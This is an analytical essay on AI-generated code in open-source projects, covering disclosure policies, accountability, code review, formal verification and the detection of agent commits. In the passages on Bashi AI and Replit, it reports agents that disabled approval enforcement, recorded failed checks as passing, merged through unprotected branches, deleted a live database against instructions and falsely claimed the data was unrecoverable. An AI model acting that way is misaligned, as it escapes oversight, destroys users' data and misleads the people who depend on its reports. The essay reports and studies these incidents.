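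Maintainers still wanted the information during review. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report by LWN, a news site for Linux developers, from that month's summit. The report describes a suggestion to put the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, instead of the permanent changelog. One maintainer had made much the same case in July, arguing that a note that mainly helps the reviewer has no place in the project's history. Another developer preferred a standard tag because people can search for it, unlike a vague paragraph.

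LPAR objects that without tags nobody will be able to tell readily whether a serious defect came from AI-generated code. Tracing a defect would indeed be less convenient, though an investigator could usually still find the cover letter in the public archives of the kernel's mailing lists. Counting AI's share of past defects would take far more work, but such a count was already unreliable because only a tenth of commits carried the tag.

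Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, treated the decision to drop the tag requirement as final on 15 October. A day later, Linuxiac reported that several prominent maintainers backed the patch but that it had not yet been merged into the kernel. The patch would not change the human submitter's duties.

### Whether AI is just a tool

The argument about tags is part of a broader one about whether AI needs its own rules. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over the kernel, thinks it doesn't. In a mailing-list reply in January, Torvalds (2026) saw no point in writing documentation about "AI slop" (poor work mass-produced with AI) because the people who submit it won't label it. "The documentation is for good actors," he wrote. By July he was telling critics that they could copy the project and develop it separately, or leave.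 In that message, which Willison (2026) quotes, he called AI "a tool, just like other tools we use". Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that a test version of the kernel in November contained many AI-assisted fixes.

Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), a kernel developer at Oracle, had argued in January that calling LLMs just another tool meant assuming the kernel was immune to the harm they do. PC Gamer reports that he told colleagues they were noticing "a lot more LLM slop than we used to". In an earlier debate covered by LWN, Hildenbrand worried about contributors who couldn't explain their own patches and would pass his questions back to the AI. Older tools made programmers faster, but someone who didn't understand the kernel still had trouble producing a patch that looked right. An LLM makes this much easier, and the maintainer has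 to do the checking that the contributor skipped.

When Laurent Pinchart argued in October that the kernel project should state clear expectations about AI even if some people ignored them, Torvalds replied sarcastically that it might as well ban compilers and make everyone write assembly code, the low-level instructions that compilers normally produce. The comparison is weak because a compiler translates a program by fixed rules, and the project doesn't ask contributors to read the compiler's output line by line. Under its AI policy, it does ask them to review everything an LLM writes.

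Torvalds has a stronger argument about people who won't label their work. A maintainer pointed out in July that contributors can deny using an LLM and nobody can prove otherwise, so projects shouldn't rely on a tag to keep out bad patches. But that doesn't justify no longer asking honest contributors for something that helps reviewers. If documentation is for good actors, as Torvalds says, it is a suitable place for Pinchart's request.

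### What 281 projects ask for

The kernel is a single, unusual project. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, published in September 2026 by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, surveys many more. They searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub for AI rules in dedicated policy files, contributor guidelines and instruction files for coding agents. After removing false matches by hand, they had policies from 245 projects. They added 36 from other well-known projects and organisations, including Linux, and divided the 281 policies among themselves to classify. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies on six questions and agreed on 162 of the 180 answers, or 90%.

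| What the policy does | Policies | Share of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 234 | 83.3% |
| Forbids it | 42 | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 189 | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 137 | 48.8% |
| States that disclosure isn't required | 13 | 4.6% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 122 | 43.4% |

A "high" level of involvement means that contributors must, for example, review, understand and test what the AI produced. The percentages cover only the projects where the search found a policy, about one in eight of the 2,000. Most policies are also very new. In a separate set of 92 dedicated policy files, 84 dated from 2026, and about half had already changed.

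Many projects are stricter about AI in conversation than in code, and 27.8% of the policies forbid it in comments, discussions or reviews, twice the share that permit it there. This is a sensible response to Hildenbrand's worry, because a maintainer who asks why a patch works wants to know whether the contributor understands it.

No policy exempts contributors from responsibility, but the policies differ on whether anyone else is also responsible. Mastodon, a social network, calls the human contributor "the sole party responsible for the contribution". The policy for uv, a tool for Python programmers, divides responsibility. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) quotes its statement that "we are responsible for any code we merge and release". Dividing responsibility seems better, because a maintainer who accepts a patch could have refused it, and users get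 the program from the project rather than from the contributor.

The projects' disclosure rules differ widely on where contributors should declare AI use and what they should say about it. Hora and colleagues counted 105 times that policies specified a place, of which 68 were the pull request description and 28 the commit message. A few policies ask for both. Since 137 policies require disclosure, at least 32 of them don't specify a place. Of the 122 stated requirements for what to disclose, 56 were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the agent's name, 16 for the extent of the use and nine for the model version.

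Some of the rules directly conflict. Apache Kafka, a system for moving data between programs, accepts a "Co-Authored-By" line for AI help. RustPython, a version of the Python language, asks for "Assisted-by" with the agent and model, and tells contributors not to use "Co-authored-by". Requests, a popular Python library, requires contributors to remove any co-author credit for an LLM and "take full ownership of every line". A project can therefore hold contributors responsible for their code while rejecting one way of disclosing that AI helped write it.

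A few projects ask contributors for the level of AI involvement instead of a name. PicoClaw, an AI assistant, has them choose between fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated and mostly human-written. Kornia, a computer vision library, has a similar scale but accepts that the line between "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated" can be fuzzy, and doesn't penalise people who choose the wrong label.

### When AI use is "significant"

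Other policies require disclosure only above a certain amount of AI help and leave the contributor to judge the amount. Hora and Robbes, who studied 118 policies from 1,000 popular projects in May 2026, found that such rules often depend on words like "significant", "substantial" and "meaningful".

Suppose that a calendar program shows the wrong year for some dates in late December. An AI agent finds the cause and writes an eight-line fix. The contributor reads the fix, writes 120 lines of tests by hand and submits everything together. One reader of the policy counts lines and finds that about 6% of the contribution came from AI. Another looks at what users will actually run, and all of that came from AI. Here is how they might apply the rules of four real projects:

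| Project and trigger | Reader who counts lines | Reader who looks at what users run |
|---|---|---|
| Docusaurus: a "significant portion" of the code is AI-generated | No disclosure | Disclosure |
| Hugo: AI generated a "substantial part" of the contribution | No disclosure | Disclosure |
| Julia: the pull request contains "substantial contributions" from an AI tool | Probably no disclosure | Disclosure |
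| Oh My Zsh: the contributor used AI tools "meaningfully" | Probably disclosure, since the agent found the cause | Disclosure |

Both readers are honest, and neither has misread the policy. A maintainer who sees no declaration can't tell whether the contributor used no AI or applied the first reading. The kernel's tag had the same weakness. In July, one developer asked how much help required an "Assisted-by" line and listed sample cases, starting with having an LLM write the whole patch in one go.

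The Godot project, which develops a program for making video games, has tried to be more exact. Under its definition, quoted by Hora and colleagues, whether code is "substantial" depends on its amount and complexity, the contributor's experience, the part of the program and the risk of accepting it. The project presumes that anything under 15 lines is trivial "unless otherwise shown", so the calendar fix would probably need no disclosure.

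The policy justifies the 15-line figure partly by copyright, which often doesn't cover very short pieces of code. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. The software error behind the last Therac-25 overdose was a single instruction that added one to a counter instead of setting it to a fixed value. Godot's other criteria would cover a change like that only if the contributor had already recognised the risk.

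A project can avoid the problem by requiring contributors to disclose all AI use. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires disclosure of "all AI usage in any form", along with the tool and the extent of use. The rule is clear, but it covers both a comment corrected with AI and a patch written entirely by AI, so reviewers must rely mainly on the stated extent to tell them apart. A declaration that only says AI was used will also become less informative as more programmers use AI for nearly everything.

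### Projects that ban AI code and projects that don't ask

Immich, a program for storing photos on one's own server, asks people not to submit pull requests generated with an LLM. Its stated reason is practical. The maintainers find that such code tends to need a lot of back-and-forth, which they call "a very inefficient use of our time". ClickHouse, a database, permits AI and doesn't require anyone to disclose it, because it considers AI a normal tool, "similar to an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard". (An IDE is the program in which a developer edits and tests code.)

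The two policies rest on different assumptions about who does the checking. If contributors understand and test their work before they submit it, as Torvalds also expects, their choice of tool shouldn't add much to a maintainer's work. Otherwise, a maintainer may spend hours reviewing a patch that took minutes to generate. Immich's reason could also stop applying, since the back-and-forth may shrink as agents get better at testing their own work. At least one project, the network management program NetBox, has already replaced its ban with guidance for agents.

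Better agents wouldn't settle every objection. It's FOSS reports that the council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over copyright and ethics as well as quality. NetBSD, another operating system, treats LLM-generated code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds it. This rule lets contributors disclose their use of AI and seek an exception. Under a complete ban, disclosure means admitting to breaking the rules, so contributors who use AI are less likely to tell the project.

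Contributors have no reason to hide their use of AI under ClickHouse's rules, but reviewers aren't warned about it either. They have to find the faults in a patch by reading and testing it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

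## Whether the person who signs can check the work

Engineers' seals, the kernel's sign-off line and many open-source AI policies all require a named person to vouch for the AI's work before others rely on it. This protects the people relying on the work only if the person who signs has the time and knowledge to find faults and the authority to refuse the work. Jack Gillum had too many projects to check the walkway connections himself. The Therac-25 operators could not tell that the "beam ready" message was false. Thiokol's engineers understood the danger of cold but couldn't stop the launch. Licensing boards try to guarantee all three through responsible charge, but most software projects have no equivalent.

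### The moral crumple zone

A person who couldn't have prevented a failure may still get the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. But a moral crumple zone protects the technology, because people blame the nearest human operator and go on regarding the technology as sound.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots and the computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the plane. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing. When the nose was far too high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall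 warning stopped, so the warning came back each time the pilot began to lower the nose. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice flying by hand. Elish doesn't claim that the pilots were faultless, since they had enough information to recover from the stall. She argues that designers and managers had helped create a situation that people handle badly, and that the blame went mainly to the pilots.

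Elish uses the Therac-25 as a counterexample. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had traced the overdoses to the machine, so the operators largely escaped blame. Crumple zones are more likely to form right after a well-publicised accident, when people want a culprit and few facts are available.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's only occupant was a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Uber's software detected Herzberg several seconds before the crash but didn't classify her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while the self-driving software was in control. According to Elish, the Volvo's system would probably have stopped the car in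 time.

Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, and none of its managers or engineers faced criminal charges. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

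Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, concluded in 2019 that she had been looking at her phone and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. But it also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when they monitor automation. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The prosecution dealt with Vasquez's lapse and left Uber's decisions to civil law and the safety investigators.

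### The argument that the signer is at fault

The opposing view is that nobody should sign work they can't check. By signing, an engineer assures others that they can rely on the work, so signing without checking misleads them even if the design turns out to be sound. On this view the engineer is at fault for signing, even if the AI's mistake was too subtle for a reviewer to spot. The Missouri court reasoned in much the same way about Gillum's seal. American aviation rules similarly make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Even Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't be accountable to society in the same way.

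This argument applies better to code review than to a cockpit. The Air France pilots couldn't decline the emergency, whereas a reviewer can leave a pull request open until next week, ask for a smaller one or reject it. But the argument assumes that refusal is a real option. Gillum was a senior engineer with his own firm and could have taken on less work. A reviewer whose manager expects 40 approvals a day may lose her job if she slows down, and her replacement may approve everything.

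A reviewer who knowingly approves code they haven't read does something wrong, even if the manager who set an impossible target deserves more of the blame. To decide how much blame the reviewer deserves, an investigator could ask how often they had refused to approve work before, and what happened when they did.

### How people review AI-generated code

Reviewers seem to pay more attention to code they think an AI wrote. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones between participants. People had written all of the code, so any difference came from the label. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at labelled code when it was complex. Their eye movements gave no sign that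 they read it more thoroughly, and 20 of the 32 said they hadn't changed how they judged it.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found. The extra time may have helped participants catch more faults, or they may have only looked at the same lines for longer. More promisingly, fourteen participants used the prompt shown in the label as background or as a requirement to check the code against. In the infusion pump case, a reviewer who read the prompt would have seen that the engineer never mentioned low flow rates.

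Extra attention takes time, and agents tend to submit larger changes. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) studied commits from 1,226 established repositories between June 2025 and August 2026. The median commit that carried Claude Code's mark changed 60 lines, compared with 21 for commits with no sign of AI. Participants in the eye-tracking study had up to 10 minutes for files that averaged 77 lines. At 10 minutes per 77 lines, reviewing 40 changes a day would take about 5.2 hours if each were 60 lines, and 1.8 hours if each were 21. Real changes could take longer, since the files in the experiment were self-contained and the participants didn't run tests.

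Review clearly changes some of the work that agents produce. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests underwent further changes, including bug fixes and edits to match the project's conventions. This figure can't show how many faults remained, or whether the other 54.9% needed no changes or just got less scrutiny.

Having time to check the work doesn't ensure that the person who signs understands it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave computer science students one of two AI tools and asked them to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a website. One tool was an agent that edited the code directly, and the other was a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Among the 54 students in the results, those with the agent finished faster and met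 more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average agent user would have scored below about 79% of the chatbot users.

The students then had to add features without the agent. Agent users did no worse overall, because they started from better code. But among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically also tended to understand less, although weaker students may have been more likely to do this.

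Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which developers have long since replaced. A better model would probably finish the task more accurately, but the result doesn't suggest that its users would understand the code better. Half the questions tested memory, which is a stronger reason for caution because a professional reviewer can look at the code. The agent users did not do clearly worse on questions about how changing a piece of code would affect the website's behavior, which are closer to what a reviewer needs to know.

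When people don't understand code, they look for other signs that it works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found agents' unfamiliar code hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests. It also cites an older experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. That assistant is now obsolete, so the experiment is a poor guide to how secure AI-generated code is today. But people may well still be overconfident, since they could also come to trust better models more than they should.

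All of this evidence concerns software. It may not apply to engineering design, where an engineer reviewing a drawing can often recalculate the load on a connection by hand.

### Approvals that nobody can trace

A recorded approval doesn't prove that a person made a decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses confidential financial documents. Manji led a team of three engineers and ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through one GitHub account. The company was preparing for an audit of its controls and required someone other than a change's author to approve it.

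From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version, excluding automated dependency updates, satisfied that rule. But 71 of them (27%) had no approval other than one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals by Manji, who kept no record of which was which.

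The changes were also large. Manji picked one as typical of those with an agent's mark and an engineer's approval. It changed 922 lines, which would take about two hours to read at the pace of the eye-tracking experiment. The two other engineers told Manji that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the changed lines. The late pump alarm needed that kind of review.

Manji found that the rule was bypassed in several other ways. Agents switched off its enforcement for individual merges, and a script recorded failed checks as passing. On 14 October an agent merged a chain of pull requests through unprotected branches in under a minute. These were control failures, not outages or leaks. Manji concludes that teams should keep separate records of who made a decision and whose account approved it, and should not give agents credentials that can change the controls restricting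 them.

### When the agent's action does the damage

Code review can't prevent a failure that doesn't appear in the code. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives. He had told it to make no changes. The agent also reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

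Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, didn't blame Lemkin. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones and announced a planning mode in which the agent couldn't change anything. These measures are better than asking users to supervise more closely, because Lemkin had no chance to review the deletion before it happened.

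Amazon's cloud business responded differently to an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that its solution was to delete and recreate part of a system. The newspaper said this caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region. It blamed "user error", specifically overly broad access settings, rather than AI, and argued that the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool, or without one.

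Amazon was right that an agent can delete only what its permissions allow, and somebody set those permissions. Its explanation still blamed the user and left the product's reputation intact, much as Elish would predict. Amazon then introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. That rule can work well if the second person considers what the agent could do with the access, since neither person will know in advance what it will do.

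An alternative is to approve each action separately, but people may tire of doing so. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have become careless, or they may have learned when their attention is needed. Nobody can interrupt a one-second deletion in time, so limiting the agent's permissions is safer in such cases.

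### Whether AI reviewers can replace human ones

If people can't read everything, a firm can have another AI system read it first. So far, how well this works depends heavily on the kind of fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI reviewers checked sets of five Python functions, each with one planted bug. The reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on the model and on how obscure the subject was. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs, the AI flagged something else and declared the function correct. Developers have since replaced the models, and five functions is a tiny sample, but recognizing a late alarm at low flow rates as a fault also requires knowledge of the subject.

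Newer models may describe a fault in code and still approve it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the defective behaviour as outside the original request. A signer who read the review comments as well as the verdicts could have caught those 16 faults.

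An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code if they share models, training data or tools. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raises this risk, though its data couldn't establish how often it happens. AI reviews can also distract human reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor problems, but didn't find a larger number of serious ones or save time. An AI reviewer is most useful as an addition to human review, for instance to list situations that the tests don't cover.

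### What a machine-checked proof covers

A test shows that a program works for the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program has some property for *every* input the proof covers. It used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain the method:

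1. The project takes an existing fuzz test, a small program that feeds random data to a library to try to crash it. It compiles the test and the library into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor.
2. Software combines that program with mathematical models of the processor and operating system, and generates an exact statement that the program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.
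3. Claude writes a proof of the statement. If it finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the patched version.
4. A separate program, Rocq, checks every step of the proof.

The project did this for 239 fuzz tests and found hundreds of bugs in the process. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but nobody needs to read them because Rocq rejects any step that doesn't follow. Rocq's check is a much stronger substitute for human reading than an AI reviewer's opinion. People still have to trust Rocq, the models of the processor and operating system, and the statement being proved.

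Lim and colleagues think that the statement is the weak point, because a fuzz test usually exercises a library in only one way. In their example, a library reads data in chunks, and the fuzz test reads one chunk and stops. A proof that this test never crashes would be correct, but it would miss a bug in the second read. If a user asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, the second request should return the remaining 24 bytes. The library checks the request against the size of the whole file, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The researchers favour tests that allow every legitimate sequence of calls, and have published some for 29 libraries, but it is harder to prove that these tests never crash.

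A proof of an entire operating system kernel has similar limits. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of proof for xv6, a small kernel with 6,657 lines of code, and found 11 bugs in the kernel. The proof shows that the kernel doesn't crash, but not that every process keeps making progress or that one process can't leak data to another. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore wants people to state which properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

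A proof that the pump's software never crashes would also hold for the version with the late alarm, because a late alarm isn't a crash. The manufacturer would need to prove that the alarm sounds within a set number of seconds of a blockage, at every flow rate the pump allows. But an engineer who forgot about low flow rates when instructing the agent could also leave them out of the statement to be proved, and the proof would then succeed without covering them.

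| Automated check | What it can establish | What the signer still vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gave the expected results in the cases tried | The cases include the dangerous ones, and the expected results are right |
| AI review | The reviewer reported certain problems, or none | Somebody has dealt with the reported problems and looked for others |
| Machine-checked proof | The stated property holds under the stated assumptions | The property is the one users need, and the assumptions match the product |

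The proof's assumptions are easy to overlook. If the manufacturer uses one of the 123 libraries on a different processor, or without Claude's patches, the proof doesn't cover the program in the pump. In a regulated industry, the manufacturer may also have to justify its trust in the checking tools, a process called tool qualification.

With a suitable proof, the signer has far less to read. The requirement for the alarm might fit on one page, and an engineer who knows infusion pumps could check it without understanding how the agent wrote the smoothing routine. She would need to know how slowly hospitals run their pumps and how long a patient can safely go without the drug. She would also need the authority to hold the release if nobody could give her those facts.

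## Whether people disclose AI use, and whether anyone can tell

Knowing what an AI contributed to a change helps reviewers decide how to check it. To find out, they can look for a record, ask the contributor, or guess from the change itself. But records depend on software settings, contributors often have reasons not to disclose AI use, and even the best guesses are unreliable.

### Marks that agents leave by default

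Most public evidence of AI-written code comes from trailers that coding agents add to commits automatically. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code adds a "co-authored-by Claude" line by default, which users can change or remove. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) reports that commits by OpenAI's Codex looked exactly like human work until its developers added a default trailer in February 2026. Users can remove that trailer by leaving one setting blank.

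Cursor, another popular agent, marks commits in two ways. One user complained that commits still named Cursor's agent after he or she had switched off attribution. A reply on the company's forum, *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, explained that the setting removes only the "Made with Cursor" line added by the local program, and that the agent's signature comes from a different system. Developers can therefore disclose AI use without meaning to, just as early Codex users hid it without deciding to. Some maintainers also delete attribution lines before accepting a patch, even if the contributor wants to keep them.

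Some people use the settings to disclose more. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) shows developers how to make Claude Code the recorded author of its commits, so a person's name appears only on commits they make by hand. The same configuration turns off the co-author line, so a researcher who counted only co-author lines would miss some of the developers who are most open about using AI.

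A default setting can also credit an AI that wasn't used. In March 2026, Microsoft added a feature to its code editor, VS Code, that adds "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits containing AI-generated code. The feature was initially off, but in April Microsoft turned it on by default without telling users or mentioning it in the release notes, as Rudra reported for It's FOSS. The editor then added the line to commits that people had written without Copilot. TechRadar reports that this happened even to users who had turned off Copilot's chat features, and that Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119 after complaints. For someone investigating a fault, a false credit line may be worse than a missing one because it looks the same as a true one.

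In AI World's count for critical open-source software, the share of commits with an agent as co-author rose fivefold between October 2025 and May 2026. During those months, Codex began adding a co-author trailer and VS Code added false ones, so part of the increase may come from new settings rather than changes in people's habits. Nobody seems to have measured how much.

The data in Kraishan's *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) suggest that defaults strongly affect whether developers disclose AI use. Among commits whose messages mentioned Claude, 80.5% explicitly credited it with some of the work, compared with 9.0% of those that mentioned Copilot. Kraishan attributes the difference to the cultures that have grown up around the tools. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code usually added the credit itself, whereas developers who accepted Copilot's suggestions in their editor had to add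 it by hand.

Kraishan collected 14,300 commits by searching GitHub for messages that contained terms such as "copilot", "claude" or "ai generated". Because of this search, 95.2% of the sample mentioned AI, which doesn't mean that 95.2% of developers' commits involve it. In 64.8% of the sample, the message only mentioned a tool, as in "Adding Copilot support", which may describe a feature that somebody wrote without AI. The 29.5% that explicitly credited AI is not the share of AI users who disclose, because the search would rarely have found developers who used AI without saying so.

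The paper's description of its sample is also inconsistent. It says that every repository had at least 100 stars and dated from before 2023. But according to its own figures, 92.8% of the commits came from repositories with fewer than 100 stars, and most came from repositories created in 2023 or later.

Even researchers who use the trailers more cautiously miss some AI use. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, found 7.8 million commits with Claude's co-author line and used the date of each developer's first one as the adoption date. They assumed that the real date could be a month earlier, because people often try an agent in private first. They also call detection from commits a lower bound, since accepting an AI's autocomplete suggestions leaves no trace in the commit.

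### Records of individual lines

A trailer applies to a whole commit. If the infusion pump's engineer had written new sensor code herself and submitted it together with the agent's smoothing routine, the trailer wouldn't show who wrote which. Agent Trace, a draft format that Cursor published in January 2026, and Git AI, an open-source tool, aim to record this line by line. The process is roughly as follows:

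1. Before the agent edits a file, the tool saves the current version.
2. After the edit, it compares the two versions and assigns the new lines to the agent, with the model's name and a link to the conversation.
3. If a person later rewrites some of those lines, the tool updates the record.
4. When the developer commits the change, the tool stores the record alongside the code.

With such a record, an investigator could trace the line that delayed the alarm to the instruction that left out low flow rates, provided the conversation still exists. Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic, though users can choose a longer period or save no sessions at all. Hospitals might take much longer than 30 days to notice a late alarm, so the manufacturer would have to set a longer period before the work began.

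Line records also have gaps. If an engineer copies code from a chatbot's website and pastes it into a file, the tool may record it as her own typing. Git AI keeps its records in Git notes, which are attachments to commits, and Git doesn't normally send notes with the code. The records can stay on one engineer's laptop unless the tool or the team sets up a way to send them.

People who have to write their own disclosures often name the AI tool without saying what it did. Parreira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, studied a master's course at Cornell Tech that required students to disclose any AI use. In autumn 2025, 66% of the 60 active repositories had documentation that named an AI tool, but only 42% had documentation that credited a tool with a particular contribution. The researchers found no commits with an AI agent's trailer.

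Nobody knows how many of the students used AI, so these percentages don't show what share of AI users disclosed it. The 66% may also include tools that students built into their devices, such as a language model for a talking gadget, as well as tools that helped them write code. Parreira and colleagues cite interviews with the 2023 class, which found that every group had used generative AI and that most had used it more than they had disclosed.

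### Guessing from the commit itself

If someone removes the marks, software might still recognise an agent's work by its style. Horikawa and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. Only about 170,000 of these were agents' commits, so this is a different collection from Quispe and Xu's. They removed trailers and tool names from the text, trained several detectors on some of the repositories, and tested them on others. The main test used 2.7 million commits, of which 5.9% came from agents.

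The best detectors reached an AUC of 0.859. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC doesn't measure how well a detector would work for a maintainer, who gets a stream of mostly human commits, not pairs with one of each kind, and has to choose a score above which to flag them.

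What she needs to know is the detector's precision, meaning the share of flagged commits that really came from agents. The highest precision on the full test was 0.332, from a detector that looked at the words in the message and the code changes. It flagged 49.7% of the agent commits. Applied to 100,000 commits, those rates give approximately these numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
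| Agent commits | 2,930 | 2,970 | 5,900 |
| Commits labelled human | 5,900 | 88,200 | 94,100 |
| Total | 8,830 | 91,170 | 100,000 |

Of every 1,000 commits the detector flags, about 332 come from agents and 668 are labelled human. It flags about 50% of agent commits and 6.3% of those labelled human, so an agent commit is about eight times as likely to be flagged. Most flags still fall on commits labelled human because the test set has 16 times as many of them.

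The same detector would be more precise in a project where agents made more of the commits. If they made half of them and the error rates stayed the same, about 89% of flags would be correct. But the detector would still miss half of the agents' commits, and the error rates would probably change.

The detectors rely mostly on how long the commit message is and how much code changed. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words and the median human one has 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the word-based detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. An engineer could probably hide most signs of an agent's work from these detectors by asking it for short messages and small commits.

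Detectors also transfer badly to agents they haven't seen. When Claude Code was left out of the training data, the word-based detector's AUC for Claude Code was 0.524, barely better than chance. Another detector, trained once in June 2025, got worse at recognising Copilot's commits until May 2026, then improved without retraining. During the decline, fewer of Copilot's commits carried its standard template lines. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a stronger AI used as the judge, did only about as well as the simpler detectors.

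The labels are uncertain. The researchers labelled a commit "human" if they found no AI mark and no sign of an automated account. Codex left no mark until February 2026, and the commits under test date from June 2025 onwards, so some of its work is probably labelled human. If a fifth of the 668 supposed false alarms were unmarked AI work, the precision would be about 47% instead of 33%. But the detector may also have missed some unmarked AI work, and Horikawa and colleagues say they don't know which way the errors bias the results. People who deliberately remove the marks may also write differently from those who leave them on.

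One pull request to an open-source media player changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no AI agent's mark on any commit. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed his comment. The contributor said that AI had helped only with autocompletion. The size of the change makes the maintainer's suspicion understandable, but neither the code nor the endorsements can prove it.

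### What it costs to be open

People who disclose AI use may lose some of their colleagues' trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people or organisations that did or didn't disclose it. Participants consistently had less trust in those who did. In one experiment, students trusted a professor about 16% less when the professor admitted to using AI for grading. Disclosure reduced trust even when it was compulsory or worded more softly. But trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

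Most of those experiments had little to do with engineering. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, in which 1,026 engineers at a technology company assessed the same piece of Python code. The researchers told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, although they rated the code about the same. The reduction was 13% when they thought the author was a woman and 6% when they thought it was a man. Engineers who hadn't adopted AI themselves judged the author most harshly.

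The experiment therefore shows harm to the engineer's reputation but not to the code's chances of approval. That harm may have shrunk since 2025, because engineers who use agents every day have less reason to look down on colleagues who do the same. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since coding agents became common.

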